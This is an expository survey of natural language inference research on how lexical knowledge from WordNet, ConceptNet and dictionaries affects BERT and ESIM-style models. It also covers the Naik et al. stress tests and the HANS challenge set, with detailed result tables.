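Li and colleagues conclude that human-made and pretrained knowledge complement each other. Adding KIM raises BERT's score by 9.1 points, but adding ESIM, which uses no WordNet knowledge, raises it by 5.5. Different models make different mistakes, so almost any second model will be right on some pairs that BERT gets wrong.

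KIM adds more than ESIM partly because it is more accurate overall. On the pairs that BERT missed, KIM kept 42% of its usual accuracy, and ESIM kept 39%. If WordNet supplied much that BERT lacked, KIM should have kept considerably more than ESIM. The ratios are nearly the same on the mismatched half, at 44% and 42%. GPT added little, perhaps because its pretraining and similar design led it to make many of the same mistakes as BERT. A second BERT trained with another random seed would be a good control, since it would show how much any retrained model adds.

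Individual examples fit the idea of complementary knowledge better. KIM, but not BERT, correctly labelled a pair in which two people "inside" a cafe become two people "outside." Li and colleagues found that KIM was usually more accurate when WordNet contained the relevant relation, and that BERT did better when WordNet lacked it, as with "sun-lit" and "moon-lit." They chose these cases from pairs that only one model labelled correctly, so the cases cannot show how much a combined model would gain.

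### Adding WordNet to BERT

Li and Sethy built such a combined model by using the method from their smaller model in BERT. Each of the parallel attention calculations in a layer is called a head, and in head $i$ the bonus for related words is a fixed number $b$:

$$\text{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(QL_i)(KR_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b\,B_i\right) V W_i$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the word vectors, and $L_i$, $R_i$ and $W_i$ are matrices that the model learns. The fraction gives a score for how well each pair of words matches, and $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a suitable range. $B_i$ is a table with a 1 for each pair of words that has relation $i$ and a 0 for every other pair. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

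Li and Sethy's method resembles KIM's alignment bonus, but KIM adds the same bonus for all five relations. In Li and Sethy's method each relation affects its own head, so later layers can learn to tell an antonym from a synonym. Their bonus is also much larger. In their smaller models they set $b$ to 10, which multiplies a related word's weight by about 22,000 before scaling, while KIM's best bonus with all of SNLI multiplied it by about 1.2.

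In BERT they changed five of the twelve heads in each of the first three layers, and applied the bonus only between words from different sentences. These were the results:

| Training data | SNLI, without → with WordNet | Breaking NLI, without → with WordNet | Gain on Breaking NLI in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.5% → 90.1% | 91.1% → 94.1% | 3.0 |
| SNLI + MultiNLI | 90.2% → 90.6% | 93.2% → 93.9% | 0.7 |

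The 3.0-point gain removed about a third of BERT's errors and brought it level with the human estimate for this test. Recall rose on both main labels, from 91% to 94% for contradictions and from 96% to 97% for entailments, so BERT was not just answering "contradiction" more often. Recall on neutral pairs also rose, from 11% to 23%, but the test has only 47 of them.

With MultiNLI added to the training data, the scores of BERT with and without WordNet differed by only 0.7 points. That difference could be due to chance, because Li and Sethy give only one score for each version. MultiNLI alone raised the score of plain BERT by 2.1 points, so the extra training data and WordNet seem to correct some of the same errors.

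A much smaller model with the same general design as BERT but no pretraining gained far more. When it was trained only on SNLI, adding WordNet raised its accuracy from 41.4% to 58.0%, which was still more than 30 points below plain BERT. BERT has about eight times as many parameters, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Pre-training with Structured Knowledge for Improving Natural Language Inference*, added relations to BERT in three places: its attention, an extra attention layer, and a new layer before the final classifier. In the attention, they changed each weight $a_{ij}$ to

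$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + a_{ij}\,e'_{ij}$$

where $e'_{ij}$ is the average of KIM's five relation values for the two words. For a pair of antonyms the average is 0.2, so their weight grows by a fifth, about the same as in KIM. Averaging hides which relation the words have, but the other two additions can preserve this information.

When WordNet has no entry for a word pair, Yang and colleagues use ConceptNet, a large database of general knowledge that lists nearly three times as many antonym pairs. For the Breaking NLI test, they trained their models on SNLI. They report that their models beat earlier BERT-based models on SNLI, MultiNLI and Breaking NLI. Xiaodan Zhu, one of the researchers, also helped develop KIM.

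### ConceptNet graphs and Wiktionary definitions

The network of relations around the words may also contain useful information. Kapanipathi and colleagues find the concepts in ConceptNet that match words in the two sentences, add the neighbours of those concepts, and discard the less relevant ones, since "girl" alone has over a thousand neighbours. A second neural network turns the remaining graph into a vector, which the classifier receives together with the output of an ordinary NLI model. This design works with any NLI model that produces a vector, whereas KIM's additions are specific to ESIM.

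| Text model, trained on SNLI | Without ConceptNet | With ConceptNet | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| match-LSTM with GloVe | 65.1% | 78.7% | 13.6 |
| match-LSTM with BERT's vectors | 59.4% | 77.6% | 18.2 |
| HBMP, a sentence encoder | 60.3% | 63.6% | 3.3 |

As with KIM, scores on the ordinary SNLI test changed by less than a point. HBMP passes about 14,000 numbers to the classifier, compared with 900 from the graph, and Kapanipathi and colleagues suspect that its gain was small because the text has much more influence than the graph. A fourth comparison, with Decomposable Attention, is less reliable because the score without ConceptNet comes from another paper.

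The graph network treats all ConceptNet links alike, so it has no direct information about whether a link connects synonyms or antonyms. Its starting vectors may contain some of that information, because the methods that produce them do use the type of link. Still, the type of relation was the most useful part of WordNet for KIM, and ignoring it here may help explain why no version matched KIM's 83.5%. Kapanipathi and colleagues give another explanation, that WordNet contains just the kind of lexical information that Breaking NLI tests.

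External knowledge can also make a model worse. An earlier system, ConSeqNet, takes as input the sequence of ConceptNet concepts mentioned in the two sentences, without the links between them. In Kapanipathi and colleagues' implementation, it lowered match-LSTM's score from 65.1% to 61.1%. They call this result surprising, but a list of concepts without links adds little information beyond the words already in the sentences, and none about which of them exclude each other.

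Another source of knowledge is dictionary definitions. KETM, a model built by Jiang and colleagues, looks up each word in Wiktionary and compares the definitions from the two sentences in the same way as it compares the sentences. Because many definitions are irrelevant, a learned gate controls how much they affect the result. In their example, the model has to infer that a man with a saxophone is holding an instrument. The definition of "saxophone" includes the words "musical instrument," which connect the two terms.

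KETM, trained on SNLI with ELMo embeddings, scored 87.7% without the definitions and 91.2% with them. Even the version without definitions beat KIM. Jiang and colleagues also report that definitions raised ESIM from 65.8% to 78.8%, but they do not mark the lower score as their own run, so the two versions may differ in other ways. On SNLI, the definitions helped most when the model had only 1% of the training data. The gain shrank to 1.6 points with 10% of the data and 0.6 with all of it, similar to how KIM's advantage had shrunk.

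### Relations supplied in a prompt

No method from 2025 or 2026 for adding word knowledge appears to have a published score on Breaking NLI. In the closest recent experiment, *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) added ConceptNet relations to the prompts of two large language models. They tested the models on 1,104 varied sentence pairs from the SuperGLUE benchmark, with entailment and non-entailment as the only labels. When the prompt listed the direct relations between words in the two sentences, Llama 3.2 went from 60.0% to 59.8% and Phi-3 medium from 76.8% to 77.3%.

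Relations supplied only at test time had also barely helped Li and Sethy's small model. A language model can at least interpret the listed relations, but its training may not have taught it how much weight to give them.

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez got better results by sorting the relations into four groups: synonyms and broader terms; opposites and co-hyponyms; narrower terms; and words for which ConceptNet has no relation. They asked the model for a label once with each group, then trained a decision tree on labelled examples to combine the four answers. This raised Llama 3.2 to 63.5% and Phi-3 to 77.9%. On SNLI, the larger Llama 3.1 improved from 63.1% to 74.7%, while the medium Phi-3 barely changed.

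The decision tree may account for much of the improvement. A simple majority vote over the same four answers did about as well as the model without ConceptNet, or worse. The tree learns from labelled pairs, so it can also correct a model's tendency to choose one label too often. Training the same tree on four answers given without ConceptNet would separate the tree's effect from ConceptNet's.

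## Stress tests that append phrases or swap in antonyms

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) used automatic edits to generate six NLI stress tests, including the antonym test that Li and colleagues used to compare BERT and KIM. Naik and colleagues started from the errors of Nie and Bansal's stacked encoder, which was the best sentence encoder on MultiNLI at the time and is closely related to the one that Glockner and colleagues ran on Breaking NLI.

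Naik and colleagues sampled 100 of its errors on the matched development data and sorted them by probable cause. They attributed 29% to word overlap, 13% to negation words such as "not," 12% to missing world knowledge, 5% to antonyms, 4% to numbers, 3% to a premise much longer than the hypothesis, and 3% to faulty grammar or spelling. Another 6% were unclear even to people, and 26% had no obvious cause. A sample from the mismatched data gave similar shares. These categories are guesses about what misled one model, and Naik and colleagues used the stress tests to check them on a large scale with other models.

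The word-overlap category combines two opposite errors. The encoder wrongly predicted entailment when the sentences shared many words, and predicted "neutral" for real entailments when they shared very few. The stress test named after this category covers only the second error, which has caused some confusion.

### The six edits

| Test | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | replaces a word with its WordNet antonym | "I love the Cinderella story" → "I hate the Cinderella story" |
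| Numbers | changes a number, adds "more than" or "less than," or both | "350 pounds of cement" → "less than 750 pounds of cement" |
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" |
| Length mismatch | adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | "... such a turbulent history and true is true and true is true ..." |
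| Spelling errors | swaps two adjacent letters in a word of the hypothesis, or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | "I saw Tipper with him at teh movie" |

For the antonym test, a program guesses the sense of each noun and adjective in a sentence from the MultiNLI development data, then replaces one of them with an antonym. The original sentence becomes the premise, the edited one the hypothesis, and the label is always contradiction. This produced 1,561 matched and 1,734 mismatched pairs. Three annotators checked 100 of them, and for 86, at least two agreed that the pair was a contradiction. Some labels are wrong because the text is conversational. For example, the program may change a stray "yes" at the end of a sentence to "no." A model with perfect word knowledge might therefore score well below 100%.

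MultiNLI contains few numbers, so the premises for the number test come from algebra problems. To make an entailment, the program changes a number in the premise and adds a phrase such as "less than" that keeps the statement true. For example, "has 350 pounds of cement" entails "has less than 750 pounds of cement." To make a contradiction, it either changes the number without adding a phrase or adds the phrase to the original number, as in "less than 350 pounds." Reversing an entailment gives a neutral pair, because someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. The test has 7,596 pairs, split equally among the three labels. Annotators accepted 91% of the labels in a sample of 100 and judged 98% of the pairs trivial for a person.

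### Why the added phrases should not change the label

The other tests keep the labels of the MultiNLI pairs they modify. For the three that add a phrase, Naik and colleagues justify this with propositional logic. "True is true" is a tautology, a statement $T$ that holds in every possible situation. The statement "$h$ and $T$" is therefore true exactly when $h$ is true, and the same goes for the premise $p$:

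$$(p \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \Rightarrow h \wedge T) \iff (p \wedge T \Rightarrow h)$$

So a premise that entails the hypothesis $h$ also entails "$h$ and $T$," one that contradicts $h$ also contradicts "$h$ and $T$," and a neutral pair remains neutral.

People mostly label the edited pairs the same way as the originals. When three annotators labelled pairs from the tests, their labels matched the original ones 91% of the time for word overlap and 85% for length mismatch. Naik and colleagues report no agreement figure for the negation test, although its phrase, "and false is not true", is probably the hardest to read.

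### Scores of the sentence encoders

Naik and colleagues tested four published sentence encoders and two simple baselines, all trained on MultiNLI. These are the scores on the matched data, except that the number test has only one version:

| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder (Nie and Bansal) | 74.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
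| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7% | 11.6% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| Mean-pooling encoder | 71.3% | 36.4% | 30.2% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Plain bidirectional LSTM | 70.2% | 13.2% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 6.3% | 30.3% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |

The stacked encoder had the best MultiNLI score but the worst scores on numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling errors, below even the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. One reason may be that the test categories came from the stacked encoder's errors.

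On the antonym test, random guessing would score about 33%, and always answering "contradiction" would score 100%. Only one model did better than random guessing. False entailments made up an average of 86.4% of the four published encoders' errors, and over 99% for the gated-attention encoder and InferSent. The mean-pooling encoder, which had the best score, answered "neutral" in a third of its errors.

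The baselines averaged 67% on the MultiNLI pairs tagged for antonyms, which usually differ in other ways too, so the low scores do not mean that these models fail on antonyms in general.

Naik and colleagues also compared easy antonym pairs, which both the best and the worst published encoder got right, with hard pairs, which both got wrong. About 90% of the easy pairs appeared in a training example labeled as a contradiction, but so did 57% of the hard ones. This agrees with Glockner and colleagues' finding that models do best on word pairs they have seen, but it also shows that seeing a pair is often not enough.

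On the number test, every model scored below chance. About 78% of the errors made by both the best and worst models were false entailments, because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) found in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* that three rules label 82% of the test correctly without comparing any numbers, so the test requires less arithmetic than it seems to. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than," the rules assign "contradiction." Otherwise, they assign "entailment" or "neutral" depending on which sentence contains the phrase.

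### How the word-overlap test works

Despite its name, the word-overlap test lowers word overlap. In the example above, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history." It contains three of the six words in the unedited hypothesis, "history," "has" and "turbulent," so the overlap is 50%. Adding "and true is true" makes it three of ten, or 30%. In general, if $k$ of the hypothesis's $n$ words occur in the premise and none of the added words do, the edit changes the overlap from

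$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{k}{n+4}$$

When an appended phrase lowers word overlap, a model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment should miss entailments and answer "neutral" more often. The antonym test replaces only one word, so overlap stays high and the same model should predict too many entailments.

Later papers do not always distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues describe the word-overlap test as exploiting models' sensitivity to high overlap. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, correctly describe it as reducing overlap to stop models from predicting entailment. A low score on the test is therefore not evidence that a model wrongly predicts entailment when a hypothesis reuses the premise's words. HANS, a 2019 challenge set, tests for that error directly.

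The errors of five of the six models fit this account. Pairs wrongly labelled neutral made up 74% to 86% of their errors on the word-overlap test, compared with 33% to 39% on the unedited data. As a share of all pairs (calculated from the published figures), these false neutrals rose from about 9–12% to 34–43%. The stacked encoder fits the account least well, although its fall from 74.2% to 47.2% is the test's best-known result. Its false neutrals rose only from 9% to 23% of all pairs, which accounts for about half of that 27-point drop.

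*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* shows the effect by label for BERT trained on MultiNLI. The scores that *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports are F1 scores, which here combine precision and recall for one label:

| Test | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length mismatch | 83.8 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
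| Word overlap | 19.2 | 83.3 | 59.4 |
| Negation | 2.4 | 81.1 | 56.5 |

With "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis, BERT recognizes few entailments but nearly as many contradictions as before.

Lower overlap can explain only part of this. *Looking at the Overlooked* reports how the accuracy of BERT models trained on MultiNLI varies with overlap in ordinary SNLI pairs. The models labelled 74.2% of the entailments correctly when overlap was between 40% and 60%, and 64.5% when it was between 20% and 40%. On pairs that are not entailments, accuracy was above 90% in both ranges. Low overlap therefore makes BERT less likely to predict entailment, but reducing overlap from 50% to 30% should lower its accuracy on entailments by about ten points. The drop in performance on the stress test is far larger, even allowing for the different datasets and measures.

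The rest may occur because models treat "and true is true" like the unsupported details that crowdworkers added to make hypotheses neutral. This would also explain why models still recognize contradictions, since a false statement stays false when an unsupported detail is added.

Naik and colleagues say the length-mismatch test also lowers the similarity between the sentences, but this is true only if similarity counts the unmatched words of both sentences. Lengthening the premise cannot reduce the share of hypothesis words found in it. The sentence encoders still lost 10 to 26 points, while Liu and colleagues found that ESIM, which compares individual words, lost only 2.5. The encoders may do worse because they encode twenty extra words in the same vector as the rest of the premise.

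### False neutrals on the negation test

The negation test lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and all the models gave more false neutrals. Naik and colleagues had expected more false contradictions, because words such as "no" and "not" had produced them in their error analysis, but the number of false contradictions did not rise.

They argue that "and false is not true" affects the models more by adding words that the premise lacks than by including the word "not." The scores support this. Adding "and true is true," which contains no negation, lowers accuracy by about 17 points on average, roughly three quarters of the drop on the negation test. "False" and "not" account for at most the remaining six points, some of which may come from the negation phrase being one word longer.

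The appended phrase mostly triggers a different error, but the bias that Naik and colleagues suspected, toward labelling pairs with negation words as contradictions, does appear in ordinary sentences. Zhou and Bansal collected unedited MultiNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain "not," "no," "any," "never" or "anything," and balanced them so that half were contradictions. A sentence encoder labelled 70.5% of all the pairs correctly but only 45.7% of the non-contradictions, which implies about 95% on the contradictions.

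### Whether the phrases are too unnatural

People rarely end a sentence with "and true is true," and Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase could make the task harder for people as well. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect what a speaker says to be informative and relevant, so a reader might look for a point to the phrase. They conclude that it did not make the task harder, because the annotators agreed with the original labels about as often as individual workers had matched the majority label on MultiNLI. In a sample of 100 edited pairs, the annotators found only two ungrammatical, both for reasons unrelated to the edit.

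That evidence supports the labels and shows that people can ignore the phrase. It is weaker evidence that a failing model relies on word overlap or negation words. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* includes a small classifier whose inputs were chosen to capture those cues: which words the sentences share, how large the overlap is, and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. If the tests measured reliance on these cues, this classifier should have scored lowest, but its F1 score for entailment on the word-overlap test was 56.7, compared with 19.2 for BERT. The paper concludes that the phrases may affect models in other ways.

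Zhou and Bansal avoid the problem with their balanced sets of unedited pairs. On pairs with high word overlap, their encoder scored 76.3% overall but 59.4% on the non-entailment pairs. The failures are smaller on these sets than on the stress tests, but they occur on sentences that people wrote and in the direction that the training data would suggest.

### Transformer models on the same tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran the stress tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. All three are pretrained Transformers, networks built around attention. RoBERTa has the same structure as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much data, and XLNet was pretrained on a different task. The last row repeats the best score on each test among the six earlier models.

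| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 64.6% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Best earlier model | 74.2% | 36.4% | 31.3% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |

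The length-mismatch test hardly affects these models, and spelling errors lower their scores by only five to seven points. Antonym scores are far higher than before, which Aspillaga and colleagues attribute to pretraining on large and varied text. Scores on the number test roughly doubled, but they are hard to interpret because simple rules can solve so much of that test.

The word-overlap and negation tests remained difficult. RoBERTa beat the best earlier model by 16 points on MultiNLI but by only 6 or 7 on these two tests. Its word-overlap score was 26 points below its MultiNLI score, a drop about twice as large as the plain LSTM baseline's.

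Aspillaga and colleagues give one score for each model and test, so small differences between the models mean little. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 100 large BERT models differing only in random seed. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched MultiNLI, yet their stress-test scores varied widely, and the MultiNLI score hardly predicted them. Zhou and colleagues found that the number test was the least stable of the six for large BERT, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over ten runs.

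Zhou and colleagues trained the models on both SNLI and MultiNLI for those runs, and the broad pattern was the same. The large versions of the three models averaged 60% to 62% on negation and 63% to 67% on word overlap. On antonyms, XLNet averaged 84.3%, close to the 86% of labels that Naik and colleagues' annotators had accepted, so models may have little room left to improve on this test.

Most of BERT's and XLNet's errors on the word-overlap and negation tests were entailments labelled neutral, as with the earlier models, but 85% to 89% of RoBERTa's errors were neutral pairs labelled entailment. The only explanation Aspillaga and colleagues offer is the extra negation words. The two labels may have been swapped in the analysis of RoBERTa's answers. A swap would make its pattern match BERT's, and would also fit the number test, where XLNet did best on entailments (90%) and RoBERTa on neutral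 pairs (89%).

Aspillaga and colleagues also tried adding "and true is true" one to five times to either the premise or the hypothesis. Adding it to the premise barely changed XLNet's accuracy, however many times they repeated it. In the hypothesis, a single copy lowered accuracy by about 18 points, but each further copy raised it, and with five it was almost back to its original level. The other two models behaved similarly.

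If low overlap caused the errors, adding more copies should have increased them. In the example about the turbulent history, five copies would reduce the overlap from 50% to 12%. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that overlap is not a strong enough signal to distract these models. A model may treat a single "and true is true" as part of the message, while five in a row are easier to recognize as noise. Repeating a clause that adds real information would test this explanation, because the correct label would be neutral regardless of the number of copies.

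## HANS, where full word overlap does not mean entailment

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The word-overlap stress test, by contrast, lowers the overlap between the two. In HANS, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge," but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A model that predicts entailment from overlap alone gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

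### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow one or more of three fallible rules:

| Heuristic | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The judge called the lawyer → The lawyer called the judge |
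| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. A grammatical unit of this kind is an unbroken stretch of the sentence, and any such stretch consists of words from the premise:

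$$\text{constituents} \subset \text{subsequences} \subset \text{hypotheses made of premise words}$$

A model that follows the overlap rule will therefore fail wherever any of the three rules fails, while one that follows only the constituent rule will fail on fewer pairs. To tell such models apart, McCoy and colleagues separated the three groups of examples so that no hypothesis in the overlap group is a subsequence of its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a constituent of its premise.

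### Why models might learn these rules

The rules usually give the right answer on the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each one:

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the other two. About 89% of the pairs to which the overlap rule applies support it. These pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so a model that gets the exceptions wrong loses almost no overall accuracy.

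Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can learn to answer "contradiction" in such cases and still apply the rule everywhere else. The other 128 include "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency," which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

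McCoy and colleagues also expected each rule to suit a certain type of model. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it can hardly avoid the overlap rule. ESIM reads words in sequence, which might favor the subsequence rule. For the constituent rule they chose SPINN, which follows a grammatical analysis of a sentence to build its vector phrase by phrase.

### How McCoy and colleagues built HANS

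For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. One of the 30 templates, with N for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb, is:

$$\text{The } N_1\ P \text{ the } N_2\ V \ \not\rightarrow\ \text{The } N_2\ V$$

HANS includes pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran." A program generated its 30,000 examples, 1,000 from each template, and half of them are entailments. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%, far less than it can on Breaking NLI.

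Templates can produce absurd sentences that give the label away. A model could reject "The book read the student" without using the premise, because books do not read. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by using nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, mostly people in various occupations and things they do to each other. To ensure that the models had training examples of the relevant uses of each verb, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each construction required. For instance, a model can recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" only if it has learned that a whole clause can follow "believed."

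HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, take the premise "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge." The label could be neutral, because both may have helped each other. It could also be contradiction, because a speaker who mentions only the judge's help implies that the actor gave none. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Merging the two labels also avoids much of the trouble that SNLI's same-event convention causes on Breaking NLI.

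### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained Decomposable Attention, ESIM, SPINN and BERT on MultiNLI. The HANS columns give the share of correct answers for each label and heuristic:

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
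| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Most of their scores on the non-entailments are below 10%, whereas choosing among the three labels at random would get two thirds of them right. Every model's average over both labels is between 50% and 55%, which on its own looks like guessing.

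Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it inevitably fails on reordered sentences. If the premise is "The judge called the lawyer," it cannot distinguish the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge" from an exact repetition of the premise. ESIM has access to word order but did no better. SPINN did slightly better on subsequences, perhaps because a sequence like "the lawyer danced" in the senator example is not a unit in its parse of the sentence.

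BERT's results varied by template. It rejected 39% of the false conclusions from conjunctions, such as "The actor saw the doctor" from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist." But it also rejected 23% of the valid conclusions from conjunctions, so only part of the 39% reflects an ability to tell the two apart. On subject-object swaps, as with the judge and the lawyer, it scored 0%. It accepted every conclusion from a passive premise, valid or not. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced," it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time and never rejected "The lawyer danced," though neither follows.

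McCoy and colleagues attribute these failures largely to the training data. Earlier work had found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information needed to handle the swaps. Training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information. SPINN's slightly better scores suggest that a model's design matters as well, but adding HANS-like examples to the training data raised most of the models' scores to nearly 100%.

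*Looking at the Overlooked* supports this explanation with a test of BERT before any NLI training. The researchers put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and had BERT fill it with "yes," "maybe" or "no." BERT got 57.5% of the HANS entailments and 53.1% of the non-entailments right, so it had no strong bias toward either label. After fine-tuning on fewer than a hundred MultiNLI examples, it got 98.3% of the entailments right but only 3.3% of the non-entailments. The bias toward entailment therefore comes from the NLI training and appears very early in it.

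### Whether HANS is too hard

People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. That score covers only the 95 participants who answered all ten control questions correctly; McCoy and colleagues excluded the other 105. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%.

Some HANS sentences are of a kind known to mislead readers. In an older experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

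McCoy and colleagues reply that people and models make different errors. The crowdworkers scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, so they did not generally accept a hypothesis just because its words appeared in the premise. The models scored close to 100% on one label and close to 0% on the other. The reply is convincing, especially since BERT failed completely on subject-object swaps, which are among the simplest sentences in the set. The more confusing templates are weaker evidence, because a model may get them wrong by misreading the sentence rather than by relying on overlap.

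### Three ways to manipulate overlap

HANS, Breaking NLI and the stress tests all appear in discussions of word overlap, but they change it in different ways:

| Test | How the hypothesis differs | Overlap | What a model must recognize | Likely error if it relies on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking NLI and the antonym stress test | one word or short phrase is new | high, for example 7 of 8 words | how the new word relates to the old one | false entailment |
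| Word-overlap and negation stress tests | it ends with an added phrase | reduced, for example from 50% to 30% | that the phrase adds nothing | false neutral |
| HANS | it reuses premise words, reordered or cut | 100% | how the words fit together | false entailment |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. BERT got more than 90% of the Breaking NLI pairs right but few of the HANS non-entailment pairs.

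### Why word relations are not enough

These differences also limit how much KIM's approach can help on HANS. WordNet helps on Breaking NLI because the label depends on how a new word relates to the word it replaced, but a HANS hypothesis contains no new word to look up.

Take the premise "Doctors visited lawyers" and the hypothesis "Lawyers visited doctors," a shortened HANS pair. Every premise word has an exact copy in the hypothesis, and KIM gives identical words a 1 for synonymy. It would find the same matches if the hypothesis simply repeated the premise. KIM's relation values depend on the two words and not on their positions, and it averages them by adding over the hypothesis words. If $\pi$ is a reordering of those words, then

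$$\sum_j \alpha_{i\pi(j)}\, r_{i\pi(j)} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

WordNet therefore contributes the same information for a swap as for a repetition, as long as the attention weights follow the words to their new positions. That information may favor entailment, since every word has a synonym in the other sentence. KIM can detect the new order only through its LSTMs, which it shares with ESIM, and ESIM scored 0% on the swaps. This argument is based on KIM's design, not on a HANS score for KIM.

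HANS requires some knowledge of individual words. "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that the lawyers resigned, but the same sentence with "probably" does not. None of KIM's five relations covers this kind of knowledge, which concerns what a word implies about the rest of its sentence.

Giving a model information about sentence structure is not enough either. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, gave BERT a graph of each sentence's meaning, which records who does what to whom. Its MultiNLI score barely changed, and its HANS score fell from 52% to 47% or 49%, depending on how they added the graphs. A version trained on the graphs without the sentences labeled 98.3% of the HANS pairs "entailment". An automatic parser produced the graphs, so some are probably wrong. Even so, the result fits the view that training on MultiNLI does little to make a model use such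 information. GPT-4o, prompted with only the sentences, scored 82%.

### Different results from the same model

BERT's 0% on subject-object swaps turned out to depend partly on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on HANS non-entailments varied widely:

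| HANS non-entailments | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, all five templates | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence, all five templates | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, all five templates | 3% | 13% | 24% |

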